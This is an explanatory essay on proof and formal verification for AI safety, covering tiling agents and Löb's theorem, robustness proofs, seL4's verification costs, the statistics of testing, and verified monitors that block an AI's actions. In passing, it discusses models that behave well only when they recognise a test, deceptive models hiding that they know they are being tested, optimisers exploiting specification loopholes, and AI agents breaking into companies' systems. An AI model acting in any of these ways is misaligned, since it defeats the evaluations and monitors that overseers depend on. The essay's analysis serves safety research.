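1. The copy will take an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
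3. So every action the copy takes will be safe.

The human builders probably trusted the original AI for just this reason. But the AI has to carry out the whole argument inside *T*, and *T* can't prove step 2 about itself unless *T* is inconsistent.

This follows from Löb's theorem. For any statement *S*, if *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S*", then *T* proves *S*. If *T* could prove step 2 in general, it could prove that conditional for every *S*, and so it would prove every *S*, including that 0 equals 1 and that every action is safe.

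The theorem's proof is short but slightly hard to follow. Assume that *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S*", and let *L* be the sentence "if *T* proves *L*, then *S*". Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves, as *L* does.

- Imagine that *T* proves *L*. Since *T* can check its own proofs, it also proves that it proves *L*, and combining this with *L* gives *S*. So *T* can show that if it proves *L*, it proves *S*.
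- By assumption, *T* can also show that if it proves *S*, then *S* is true. Putting the two together, it shows that if it proves *L*, then *S* is true.
- But that sentence is *L* itself, so *T* has now proved *L*.
- *T* can check this proof too, and *L* then gives *S*.

The awkward result is that the AI can't use this reasoning to approve even a trivial change to itself.

#### Ways around it

One option is to let each version trust only weaker versions. Let *T*₁ be *T* with an extra axiom stating that whatever *T* proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same axiom about *T*₁, and so on. An AI that reasons in *T*₂ can approve a successor that reasons in *T*₁, which can approve one that reasons in *T*, where the chain stops. An AI that reasons in *T*₁₀₀ can start a chain of a hundred successors, each able to prove slightly less than the one before.

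Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that more technical methods can avoid the obstacle, but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. They extended their results to deterministic environments the agent doesn't fully know, and very crudely to uncertain ones. Uncertainty causes trouble because new evidence can lower a probability but can't invalidate a proof. An agent may therefore later have good reason to doubt a successor it approved.

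A critic who had worked on program verification thought the difficulty was largely avoidable, because the AI chooses its own rewrites and can choose ones that are easy to verify. For example, it could divide all possible states of the world into a finite number of groups, list every move between groups that might happen, and exhaustively check the resulting small state machine.

A defender of the research replied that this method checks one rewrite in detail, while the first AI has to trust its millionth descendant, which a far more intelligent predecessor will design on principles the first AI doesn't understand. The first AI can only reason that each version approves safe successors, which leads back to step 2. This is a good answer if self-improvement goes that far. The critic also wanted a concrete case in which the obstacle had caused trouble. The defender could offer only toy models,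 since nobody could write down a real AI of this kind.

Christiano doubted the problem's importance even though he had taken part in a workshop that refined the 2013 results. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about Abram Demski's research on tiling, took a middle position. The commenter thought the research mattered for an AI that improves itself to superintelligence, but preferred work that keeps the top level of the learning algorithm fixed and lets the rest become very powerful. The builders would then need no proof about rewriting the top level, but they would need some assurance that the AI couldn't access it.

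#### Agents that reason with probabilities

Löb's theorem concerns proof, and Stuart Armstrong noticed that it doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) relied on this to sketch tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. They say an earlier version of an agent trusts a later one if it wouldn't prefer to modify the later version when given the chance.

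Their simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, meaning a response to everything it might observe. They assume that an agent's rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. The agent could then gain just as much by choosing the policy its modified self would follow, so it never strictly prefers to modify itself. The theorem is correct but nearly trivial, because an agent that makes only one decision has no later decisions to trust. No realistic system could plan every response in advance, either.

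A more realistic agent chooses each response separately, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, an agent might have to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory wiped in between. It wins $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a probability *q* that its other choice is red, it expects 5*q* from red and 10(1 − *q*) from green. Red looks better whenever *q* is above two-thirds, so the agent may press red both times and win only $5, in which case it would gain by rewriting itself to press green.

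Demski and colleagues could prove that such an agent doesn't want to modify itself only by assuming that it never falls into traps like this one. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and look for weaker ones. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned research note, relaxes one of these weaker assumptions by letting the agent be slightly wrong about its own future choices. The error carries over in full to the conclusion, so the agent's trust in itself is only approximate unless the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

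Demski and colleagues also warn that a desirable property will not generally tile by itself. A proof that an AI will go on avoiding some kind of harm has to rely on other facts about the AI, such as how it makes decisions, and those facts have to persist too. Researchers who hope to keep a property narrow therefore end up needing to study a whole description of the agent.

### Neural networks

Robustness is the standard property to verify in a neural network that classifies images. Let *x* be an image and ε a small number. The network is robust at *x* if

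label(*x*′) = label(*x*) for every image *x*′ with |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel *i*.

The property is that changing each pixel of the image by at most ε never changes the label. A proof covers every image altered this way, while testers can try only some of them, and an attacker will look for one they missed.

A common method of proof replaces each number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it, then follows the intervals through the calculation. If the final intervals are compatible with only one label, the network is robust at that image. But the intervals can grow wider than necessary. Omohundro gives an example in the discussion below *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 document he wrote with Ben Goldhaber. The function *x* − *x* is always zero, but if *x* lies between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic treats the two *x*s as unrelated and concludes that the result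 lies between −1 and 1.

The verifier can split the input range into pieces and treat each separately. Two pieces narrow the computed range to between −0.5 and 0.5, and ten narrow it to between −0.1 and 0.1. This works well with one input, but with 100 inputs, splitting each range in half creates about 10³⁰ pieces. Better methods track how the numbers depend on one another, but tracking every dependence also takes exponentially long.

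For this reason, verifiers do best on small networks. Another participant in the discussion thought that intervals would become uselessly wide for a language model such as Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, and reported that they become very wide even for tiny models on toy tasks. Omohundro hoped that AI theorem provers would find more accurate bounds, but conceded that bounding the behaviour of large networks may not be fruitful. His gatekeeper does not need such bounds because it checks only proofs about what a network proposes to do.

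Rounding is a further difficulty. Because computers round their results, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and fast hardware doesn't always add them in the same order. Omohundro pointed out that a proof can allow for every possible rounding error. The other participant replied that an adversary who controlled all those errors in a large model could probably influence its behaviour to a dangerous extent. If so, it can't be proved that the model is safe under any rounding, because that is false. Engineers would have to assume that rounding errors are harmless noise, which is a reasonable assumption about the world but not something the mathematics proves.

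Robustness has an exact definition, but a useless network can satisfy it. A network that labels every image "stop sign" is perfectly robust. Even a network that is both robust and accurate may still fail on a sign covered in snow, because snow changes some pixels by far more than the limit ε. The definition suits attacks that make faint changes to an image, but a driver may well care more about errors caused by weather.

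### Narrow proofs with a wide reach

In ordinary software, a modest specification can sometimes rule out many failures it doesn't mention. Suppose engineers prove that an online calculator returns only positive numbers, whatever its users send. An attacker who gained full control by tricking the calculator into running their own code could make it return zero. The proof therefore rules out every attack of this kind, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

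The engineers never had to define "attack", which would have been much harder than defining "positive". Almost any specification that forbids some behaviour also rules out attacks that rely on that behaviour, provided the proof covers everything an attacker could influence. That could be very useful for the software around an AI system.

A proof about a calculator's output doesn't rule out attacks that don't change the output, such as timing the calculator's replies to learn other users' numbers. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as described. A Rowhammer attack breaks this assumption by reading certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Omohundro suggests that a full solution would need a formal model of the chip's electromagnetic and material physics.

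### DNA synthesisers and locks

A proof about a physical device needs a world model as well as a specification. For example, the makers of a DNA synthesiser, which builds strands of DNA from a sequence of letters, might want it to refuse any sequence on a list of dangerous pathogens. Comparing a sequence with a list is simple, so they could prove that the software never accepts an exact match.

But the makers presumably also want the machine to refuse a sequence that is almost the same as a listed one and just as dangerous, so they must decide how similar is too similar. A rule that requires a close match may miss dangerous variants, while a looser one will refuse harmless relatives that vaccine researchers need. The makers really want to block DNA that can cause disease, and that depends on biology rather than on letters.

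Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool, set a harder version of this problem as an exercise. He asked what world model and safety specification could block unsafe outcomes in a biology laboratory without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for his biosecurity work.

#### The unpickable lock

*Provably Safe AI* proposes a "provably unpickable mechanical lock" as a demonstration project. Researchers would simulate lock designs and mechanical ways to pick them, then verify a design that none of those methods can open. Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal a "beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". He predicted that nobody would attempt it, that the attempt would fail in design or manufacture, or that someone would pick the lock. Goldhaber bet $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

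Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 unless there is a lock design with a formal proof that it cannot be picked mechanically, and at least three consistent physical copies exist. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys. If these conditions are met, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick the lock, and they may study it beforehand. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each gives half his stake to charity.

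Goldhaber later wrote that his probability of winning had fallen below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. He breaks even at about 9% at these stakes, so the bet had probably stopped being attractive to him, though he didn't concede. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried to build such a lock, the result will be weak evidence about whether one is possible and better evidence about how much interest there was in building it.

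The participants also had to consider what "picking" means. One suggested settling this in advance, since somebody might build a device that works in a way no locksmith would expect. They guessed that such a device should count, unless it was, say, a robot arm that took the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Another participant asked about an electronic key with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts. The table shows how the definition might develop.

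| What counts as picking | The problem with the definition |
|---|---|
| Moving the lock's parts one by one with a hand tool | It omits bump keys, which are filed-down keys that a burglar taps with a mallet |
| Opening the lock with any object of fixed shape other than its key | It omits a tool that senses the lock and changes shape |
| Opening the lock by any mechanical means that does no damage | It includes using the right key, so no lock can pass |

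It is also hard to decide whether trying every key counts as picking a lock. If a lock has a thousand possible keys, a burglar who carries them all and spends 10 seconds on each will open it in under three hours. If the definition of picking includes this, the designers need far more possible keys or a limit on attempts. Otherwise, they can prove the lock unpickable even though a burglar could still open it this way and rob the house.

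One participant objected to fixing the definition before the bet. Any specification will have holes that its writers didn't anticipate, so finding a good definition is a large part of the project. This participant preferred to let a trusted arbiter decide whether the definition in the eventual proof was adequate, and the bettors did appoint an arbiter. So even for a lock, people judge informally whether the formal statement means what it should. That judgement is at least feasible for a lock, because burglars, locksmiths and householders largely agree on what it is for.

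### What testing can establish

Testers need a way to recognise failures, but they don't need a formal model of the system. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*. At any higher failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. So when *n* trials produce no failures, statisticians treat 3/*n* as an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence.

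| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

One failure doesn't make the tests worthless, but it raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

Civil aviation commonly aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To support this by testing alone, engineers would need 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 342 years. Aircraft engineers therefore have to rely partly on arguments about the design, and so does anyone who wants similar assurance about an AI catastrophe.

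A test of ordinary size can easily miss rare failures. Anthropic's 141,006 cybersecurity runs included six break-ins. If such events occurred independently at that rate, a tester who looked at 3,000 runs would have an 88% chance of seeing none.

#### When deployment differs from the test

The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the system. Suppose instead that 1% of real use involves a kind of situation that the tests left out. The system might fail every time in those situations, so the limit becomes

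0.99 × 3/*n* + 0.01.

This is about 1.1% with 3,000 clean trials and still 1% with 3 billion, because more trials of the same kind can't reduce the part that comes from missing situations. Similarly, adding reviewers who share a blind spot doesn't help find a flaw that it hides.

People also change how they use a system once they trust it, and attackers look for inputs that make it fail. An attacker who finds one such input can reuse it, so a failure rate of one in a million across ordinary inputs offers little protection.

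#### When the system recognises the test

A bridge doesn't behave better when an inspector arrives, but an AI model might, as METR worried about Claude Opus 4.6.

Suppose a model recognises the test in a share *r* of the trials and always behaves well when it does. Those trials provide no evidence about how it behaves when it thinks its actions are real. Only (1 − *r*)*n* trials count, so the upper limit on its failure rate in real use rises to

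3 / ((1 − *r*)*n*).

If the model recognises 90% of 3,000 tests, the limit is 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises 99%, the limit is about 10%, and if it recognises all of them, the tests support no limit.

Testers therefore need to know *r*, but a deceptive model could hide its suspicions that it is being tested. A proof about every input has a clear advantage here because it also covers inputs that don't look like tests, so a system can't pass by behaving well only when it seems to be under test.

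### Whether narrow results add up

If researchers have established 20 narrower properties of an AI system, each with at most a 0.1% chance of failing, then the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of those chances, 2%, whether or not the failures are independent. This bound covers only the 20 properties they established.

If the evidence comes from separate tests, the chances that each limit is wrong also add up. With 20 limits at 95% confidence each, the guaranteed confidence that all of them hold is zero, since 20 × 5% is 100%. To support a 1% limit on the total failure rate with 95% confidence, each property would need about 12,000 clean trials, or 240,000 altogether. If testers could check all 20 properties in every run of the complete system, 300 clean runs would support the same limit.

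These numbers exclude harm that violates none of the listed properties. Hatfield-Dodds writes in the discussion of *Provably Safe AI* that "safety is a system property", and the system includes its social and technical surroundings. A proof that a lock can't be picked remains valid even if a burglar climbs through a window or a con artist persuades the owner to open the door.

Proofs about separate components may also fail to show that the whole system is safe. Suppose one team proves that an AI agent stays within its spending limit if the payment software reports the balance correctly. Another team proves that the software reports the balance correctly if no agent sends two orders at once. If the agent sometimes sends two orders at once, both theorems are true and the agent can still overspend. Somebody has to check that each component meets the conditions the others rely on, including conditions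 the teams never wrote down.

To get from a list of narrower properties to "running this AI system will be beneficial", researchers would need at least four further premises:

- The list is complete, so that every serious way for the system to do harm would break at least one property on it.
- The assumptions behind the separate results are compatible, and they all hold where people will use the system.
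- The properties will persist as the system learns, as developers update it and as other people adapt to it.
- The system does enough good to outweigh the harm that the properties still allow.

Engineers can make progress on checking whether assumptions are compatible, since they can write down each component's conditions and have software compare them. Tiling research addresses part of the premise about persistence, though so far only for idealised agents. Showing that the list is complete is harder, because someone has to judge what counts as serious harm and imagine how it might happen.

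The premise about doing enough good is easy to overlook because most narrower properties are prohibitions. An unplugged computer would satisfy almost any list of prohibitions, so at least one property has to require the system to do something useful.

Together, the four premises amount to the claim that a system with these properties will be beneficial. To prove that claim, researchers would first have to formalise "beneficial", and they would face the same difficulty as before. If they leave the claim informal, reviewers have to judge it, but they have less to do because they can rely on the narrower results and concentrate on what those results don't cover.

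## What proof costs, and what it saves the reviewers

The participant in the 2019 thread who doubted that proof was the only safeguard still agreed that it has one advantage: it leaves reviewers less to check. The size of that advantage depends on what else the proof relies on, and producing the proof takes work.

### How much there is to check

Suppose that people make one mistake per 1,000 lines in whatever they write, and that reviewers catch 90% of the mistakes. (Both numbers are invented.) After review, a 500-line specification has 0.05 flaws left on average and a 50,000-line design has 5, so proving that the design meets the specification cuts the expected number of flaws a hundredfold.

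A proof about an AI system that acts in the world also needs a world model, which reviewers have to check. If the world model takes 20,000 lines, about 2 flaws remain, and the hundredfold advantage shrinks to a factor of about 2.4.

| What reviewers have to get right | Lines | Flaws left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification alone | 500 | 0.05 | 95% |
| The specification and the world model | 20,500 | 2.05 | 13% |
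| The whole design | 50,000 | 5 | 0.7% |

The last column assumes that mistakes occur independently of one another.

A world model of 49,500 lines would eliminate the advantage, and a realistic one could easily be longer. A commenter on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* considered a world model meant to stop an AI from running dangerous code. It would have to distinguish safe code from code that exploits a security hole nobody has found yet, or the AI could never run anything. The commenter thought making that distinction probably requires nearly as much intelligence as the AI has.

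The comparison is somewhat unfair to proof because it counts the lines of the world model but not the beliefs about the world that informal reviewers also rely on. Keeping the catch rate at 90% is also unfair to proof, because reviewers would presumably catch more in a shorter text, at least until the only flaws left were ones they all tend to miss. With 1,000 hours, they can spend two hours on each line of the specification, but only about three minutes per line if they must also read the world model, and 72 seconds per line on the design.

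However, flaws in a specification may be more dangerous than flaws in a design. Many design flaws make a system slower or less useful, whereas a strong optimiser may seek out a gap in its specification, as the smile-maximising AI did. Suppose 1 in 100 design flaws would be catastrophic, but half of all flaws in a specification or world model would be. Then the design has 0.05 catastrophic flaws left on average, and the specification alone has 0.025. The specification with its world model has about 1, twenty times as many as the design. These results depend entirely on the assumed severities, and a design can also contain a badly chosen objective that the same optimiser would exploit. But a count of lines can't show which route is safer.

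### What the proof of seL4 cost

The seL4 kernel is a real case with published figures. A kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe how they proved that the kernel's C code always behaves as specified.

| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Writing the specification | 4 person-months |
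| Designing and programming the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| Proof work specific to seL4 | 11 person-years |
| Tools and methods for the proof | 9 person-years |

The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and its proof has 200,000 lines. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that the proof would fill roughly 3,500 printed pages. Even without counting the work of building new tools, the proof took five times as much effort as the kernel. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of this kind to need only 6 person-years of proof, for a total of 8 person-years. That is twice the estimated effort of building a kernel in the ordinary way, without that assurance.

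At seL4's rate, a 50,000-line design would need about 63 person-years of proof if effort grew in proportion to size, but it would probably grow faster. Most of the work on seL4 went into invariants, which are statements that must stay true whatever the kernel does, such as that two objects in memory never overlap. The team proved more than 150 of them. Every operation has to preserve every invariant, so a system with twice as many operations and twice as many invariants needs four times as many checks.

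The saving for readers was smaller than in the invented example. In the same notation, the specification is still a third as long as the C code, because it has to describe everything the kernel does. Klein and colleagues raise a cynic's objection that the proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They accept this, but answer that the specification uses simpler concepts that people can reason about faster, and that whole classes of bugs are gone. Trustworthy Systems compares the specification to a contract in which "you might have said something you didn't mean", but when something goes wrong, the customer at least knows that the programmers didn't cause it.

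That is worth a lot when programmers make many mistakes, as they did here. Student projects and work on a version for another type of processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or code that someone forgot to update after a change. For example, the hardware signals "no interrupt waiting" with a particular number, and one line of code checked for a different number. Many of these small mistakes could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. The figures suggest that informal use misses simple faults as well as subtle ones. They don't show that proof finds nine times as many defects as thorough testing, because nobody had tested the code systematically by then.

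The proof also assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of low-level assembly code were correct. More money could have reduced these assumptions. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) describes later work that extends the proof to the binary code the processor runs, so the proof no longer assumes that the compiler is correct.

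Writing seL4's specification took about 3% as long as the proof work specific to that kernel. The proportions would surely be different for "beneficial", because kernel designers know what a kernel should do before they start.

#### The cost of changing anything

Developers usually keep changing their software, and a proof applies only to the version they proved. Klein and colleagues found that small optimisations took little effort to verify again. A new system call took a day to design and write and less than a week to prove. But one feature that changed less than 5% of the code broke so many invariants that verifying it took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

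Updating a trained AI model can change nearly all its weights at once. A proof about those weights would have to be redone from scratch after each update, whereas a proof about a separate gatekeeper that checks the model's actions would still hold. This is another practical reason to prefer gatekeepers.

### Design limits and competition

To make the proof possible, the seL4 team restricted what the kernel could do. It ran on a single processor, since proofs about parallel programs are much harder. It ignored interrupts (signals from devices that need attention) most of the time. The team moved device drivers and decisions about how to allocate memory outside the kernel, where they still had to work but the proof didn't cover them.

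People used to think such restrictions would make verified systems uselessly slow. In the 1970s, a project at UCLA found that the simplifications needed for verification made its kernel about ten times slower. With seL4 the penalty almost vanished. Its fast route for passing a message took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for hand-written assembly code in a similar kernel. (The team hadn't yet included that route in the proof, though it used only features they knew how to verify.)

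Engineers could simplify a kernel's design and keep what made it useful, but AI lacks this advantage. The most capable AI systems are large neural networks, which verifiers handle worst. If builders had to give these up to get a proof, their systems might lose out to unproved ones that could do far more.

Losing matters because a safe system protects people only if it is used. Suppose the first powerful AI determines what happens to everyone. A careful developer's system would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe without a proof and 1% with one, and a rival's would carry 20%. If the careful developer skips the proof and has an even chance of finishing first, the overall risk is 15%. If working on the proof cuts that chance to 10%, the overall risk rises to 18.1%. With these numbers, the proof reduces the overall risk only if the developer keeps at least about a 26% chance of finishing first.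 The result would change if a rule required the rival to produce a proof too.

The questioner in the 2019 thread set the normative claim aside because of competition. They thought it overwhelmingly likely that developers would deploy powerful AI with less confidence than anyone would want, whatever safety researchers did. On that view, the useful question is which work will most reduce the risk by the time of deployment, and demanding proof doesn't help if nobody will obey the demand.

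One way to avoid the delay is to do the proofs early. In 2021, a researcher who has published several proofs about shutdown mechanisms argued that safety researchers should do this work before anyone can build such an AI, and publish designs that developers can later add quickly without advanced mathematics. This works only if the proofs hold whatever learning method the developers use. The researcher designs mechanisms with that aim, but the proofs need idealised assumptions, such as the constraint on utility preservation in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, and somebody would have to check those assumptions for each real system.

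### When AI systems write the proofs

Twenty person-years of expert work looks less daunting if machines can do most of it. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems began to write machine-checked proofs in research mathematics, including proofs of Erdős problem 124 and many of the *Annals* theorems. Because mathematics differs from systems software, these results don't show how much work it would take to verify a kernel with AI. But they make the effort required a much weaker objection to proof than it was in 2019.

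If AI reduced the proof work specific to seL4 a hundredfold, that work would take about six weeks instead of 11 years. People would still spend four months writing the specification, which no proof can check, and this step would rise from about 3% of the combined effort to 75%.

Faster proof-writing could help with that step too. Reviewers could test a definition against dozens of expected consequences, which would have been impractical when every proof took weeks. They could also change the specification without losing a year's work each time.

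When proofs take little effort, an error in the specification also becomes more dangerous, because developers can try many designs. Suppose a flawed specification lets through 1 in every 1,000 harmful designs. If each proof takes 11 person-years, nobody will submit thousands of designs, so the error may never matter. But if an AI generates and checks 10,000 harmful designs, about ten will pass with valid proofs. Unless the AI also generates many more than ten acceptable designs, a developer who takes the first design to pass could well end up with a harmful one.

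### The 2019 debate on whether proof is needed

Several participants in the thread defended proof for reasons that had little to do with the effort it takes. One who accepted the empirical claim compared a powerful AI to a genie that grants wishes. The genie is cleverer than the people making the wish and may find a loophole however carefully they word it, so an intuitive argument and a few tests won't be enough. On this view, proof-level guarantees are mainly meant to ensure that whatever the AI optimises is safe.

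This is a good argument for worrying about loopholes, but a loophole in a wish is a specification error, and proving that the genie will grant exactly what the contract says doesn't remove it. So the argument that only proof is enough against an adversary also implies that proof isn't enough unless reviewers can get the statement being proved right.

The questioner replied that researchers could do more than watch a system behave well in a laboratory. They could work out what the system's goal would lead it to do if it had great power, or look inside the system to see whether it checks for opportunities to deceive people. They would need interpretability tools that did not exist in 2019, but anyone who says that only proof will work has to argue that such tools are impossible or wouldn't solve the problem. Seven years later the tools exist in an early form, and in the auditing experiments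 with planted behaviours they helped a lot with some models and hardly at all with others.

#### Proof as a sign of understanding

The defender of the genie argument, who had also used the sorting example, then argued that proofs themselves play a fairly minor role in safety, but that people who can't produce one probably don't understand the system well enough to predict whether it is safe. The defender added that once researchers resolve the basic confusions about what it means for a physical system to want something, a team of experts should be able to produce the proofs in a year or two.

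The questioner asked how this fits with rockets and cars, where engineers seem to rely mostly on wind tunnels and crash tests. The defender answered that engineers design from principles they already understand and use tests to catch slips or a forgotten phenomenon. They also add safety factors, such as making a beam twice as strong as it needs to be, but nobody knows which number in an AI system to double.

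The point about safety factors still seems right, but it shows only that engineers need understanding, which can exist without proof. The questioner also doubted that words like "deception" have a clean definition. People can reliably recognise extreme cases even if borderline ones are unclear, and this makes testing much easier than proof. Someone who watches Bob talk to Alice may be able to see that he is manipulating her, but to prove that Bob will never manipulate anyone, they would need to define manipulation and cover every conversation he might have. The defender replied that builders can design a system to pass a check in every case, as programmers do with sorting. That requires the check to be exact, and the main disagreement was over whether it could be.

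AI provers complicate the claim about understanding. The seL4 proof, completed in 2009, showed that a team of people had grasped why the kernel worked, because they had to find the invariants themselves. If an AI finds the invariants and software checks the result, the theorem is equally true, but the people who rely on it may understand the system no better than before. They would have the guarantee without the evidence of understanding, which this defender valued more.

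#### Predicting stronger systems from weaker ones

Other participants thought people need mathematics to extrapolate from tests on today's systems. Without a mathematical model, nobody knows how to apply the results to a far more capable system. One of these participants thought behaviour might change sharply when a system becomes able to understand its own training. A system that pursues a good approximation to what people want could look fine while it is weak and go badly wrong once it can exploit the difference between the approximation and what they want.

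The questioner expected smaller failures with the same cause to come before any failure that threatened everyone, and expected people to notice, understand and fix them. The questioner conceded that others might doubt that people would fix the cause, since developers may only cover the problem up. The participant who feared a sharp change replied that very capable systems could have problems that never appear in weaker ones.

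Events in 2026 offer some evidence for both sides. AI agents broke into real companies' systems without causing a catastrophe, and developers responded by investigating and pausing some work. But some of the incidents went unnoticed for months, and it is too early to tell whether the fixes address the underlying cause.

The questioner also argued that a trained AI can't become an adversary without first learning that working against people is worthwhile, and that people could notice it learning this. Researchers may thus gain confidence that the system isn't an adversary, in which case they wouldn't need a defence that would hold against one. The participant who feared a sharp change was not willing to rely on this, and the questioner agreed that they couldn't be over 99% confident in it. That concession is significant if the stakes require more than 99% confidence, but quite small if the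 alternative is a proof that nobody will have in time.

#### How much an informal argument can carry

The questioner pointed out that people reason usefully about evolution with neither proofs nor experiments, and that some important papers on AI risk do the same. Another participant replied that those papers mostly identify problems, and a rough argument is enough to show that a danger is plausible and that nobody should run the AI yet. To show that running it is a good idea, this participant wanted a small set of assumptions, each very likely to be true, that together rule out catastrophe. They expected proofs of supporting claims, such as limits on certain kinds of error, but not a proof that the AI would do good.

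Informal reviewers can show that a design is flawed by finding a flaw, but finding none is a much weaker argument for switching the system on. This asymmetry is the best objection in the thread to premise 4. However, it applies equally to reviewers of a formal specification, and the 2019 argument needs only that the two routes be comparable.

Another participant, fairly hopeful about proofs, said there are few complicated systems in which informal reasoning alone has prevented every failure. They proposed proving an AI safe within a mathematical model, and measuring the model's assumptions by experiment or drawing them from neuroscience, evolution and physics. The questioner found this very optimistic but had no strong argument against it. The proposal also hardly competes with the mixed approach in premise 4, which already includes proofs of narrower properties.

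### Formalising without a final proof

Some researchers think formalising is worth the effort even if it never produces a proof. The researcher who wanted proofs done early has little interest in checking millions of lines of finished code, and instead uses formal methods during design. This is because it can be much easier to see how a program avoids getting stuck from an invariant than from the program's text.

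The experience with seL4 supports this. Its designers first wrote a working prototype in Haskell, a language that translates easily into the notation of the proof software, and then rewrote it by hand in C. The two versions together took 2.2 person-years, while another team had spent about 6 on a comparable kernel. Klein and colleagues recommend the method even to people who don't intend to verify anything. The first stage of the proof then led to about 300 changes in the specification and 200 in the detailed design, and about half of all these changes fixed bugs in the algorithms or the design. A team that stopped at that point would still have had a better kernel, though no theorem about its C code.

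In AI safety, the benefit may be that a vague belief becomes a claim people can dispute. A participant in the thread quoted an example that starts from "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone". In the sharper version, training can reach only a certain region of the possible weights, and no weights in that region would produce a system that works out how to kill the programmers. The quoted writer admitted that this still isn't fully precise, but a reviewer can now ask why training would stay in that region. Another participant suggested treating difficulty in formalising an argument as evidence that the argument is unsound. That goes too far for arguments about benefit, because people may struggle to formalise sound reasons too, but it is a sensible warning about an argument that looks obvious and fails when somebody tries to write it down.

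### Combining proof with testing and review

Engineers who build protection systems for nuclear reactors have a way to combine a proof with test results. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, either of two separate systems can shut down the reactor by itself. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody expected it to be faultless. It was required to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it was needed. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler.

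Two such systems tend to have trouble with the same demands, so multiplying their failure rates underestimates how often both fail together. Suppose 1% of demands are difficult, and each system independently fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest. Each then fails once in 1,000 demands. Multiplying gives one joint failure in a million, but the true figure is one in 10,000.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid this by asking a different question about the simple system. They ask for the probability that it is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in a way that matters, however long it runs. Let *p*ₐ be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand, and *p*ᵦ the probability that the simple one is imperfect. Then

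P(both fail on a random demand) ≤ *p*ₐ × *p*ᵦ.

If the simple system is perfect, the pair can't fail. If it is imperfect, assume the worst case, in which it fails whenever the complex one does. The pair then fails only when the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect. Because imperfection is a property of the whole simple system, knowing about it doesn't help predict whether the complex one will fail on a particular demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied. With *p*ₐ at 1 in 1,000 and *p*ᵦ at 1 in 100, the probability that the pair fails is at most 1 in 100,000.

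Tests provide the evidence for *p*ₐ, and Littlewood and Rushby think tests can support values down to about 1 in 10,000. A proof helps to lower *p*ᵦ, but a proved system may still be imperfect because its specification could be wrong. If reviewers are 95% confident in the specification and everything else is flawless, *p*ᵦ is at most 0.05. Tests of the simple system also help, because a single failure disproves the claim that it is perfect. Rushby's *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009) lists the hazards to formal verification and proposes how much weight an assessor might give each one. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a simple system that is only "quasi-perfect".

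The two systems could also share a fault, such as a mistaken idea of what counts as an emergency. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a term *C*, giving a bound of roughly *C* + *p*ₐ × *p*ᵦ. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value of *C* for a well-analysed protection system. In the example above, that doubles the bound, and better tests or proofs could at best reduce it to *C*. Only people who examine the requirements themselves can reduce *C*, so informal review is still needed after the proof and the tests are finished.

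The same arrangement could protect an AI system. The AI would be the complex part, which developers test and review, and a simple verified monitor would block its dangerous actions. Suppose the AI attempts a catastrophic action once in 1,000 tasks, and *p*ᵦ is 0.05. Ignoring *C*, the bound for one task is 1 in 20,000. Over many tasks it gets worse, because an imperfect monitor stays imperfect. The bound for *n* tasks is

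*p*ᵦ × (1 − (1 − *p*ₐ)ⁿ),

which is about 3% for 1,000 tasks and almost 5% for 10,000. In the long run, nearly everything depends on the monitor. A monitor for "no internet access" might well deserve a small *p*ᵦ and a small *C*. For one that had to recognise harm, both would be much larger, since the designers would rely on the same uncertain idea of harm when they trained the AI and when they specified the monitor.

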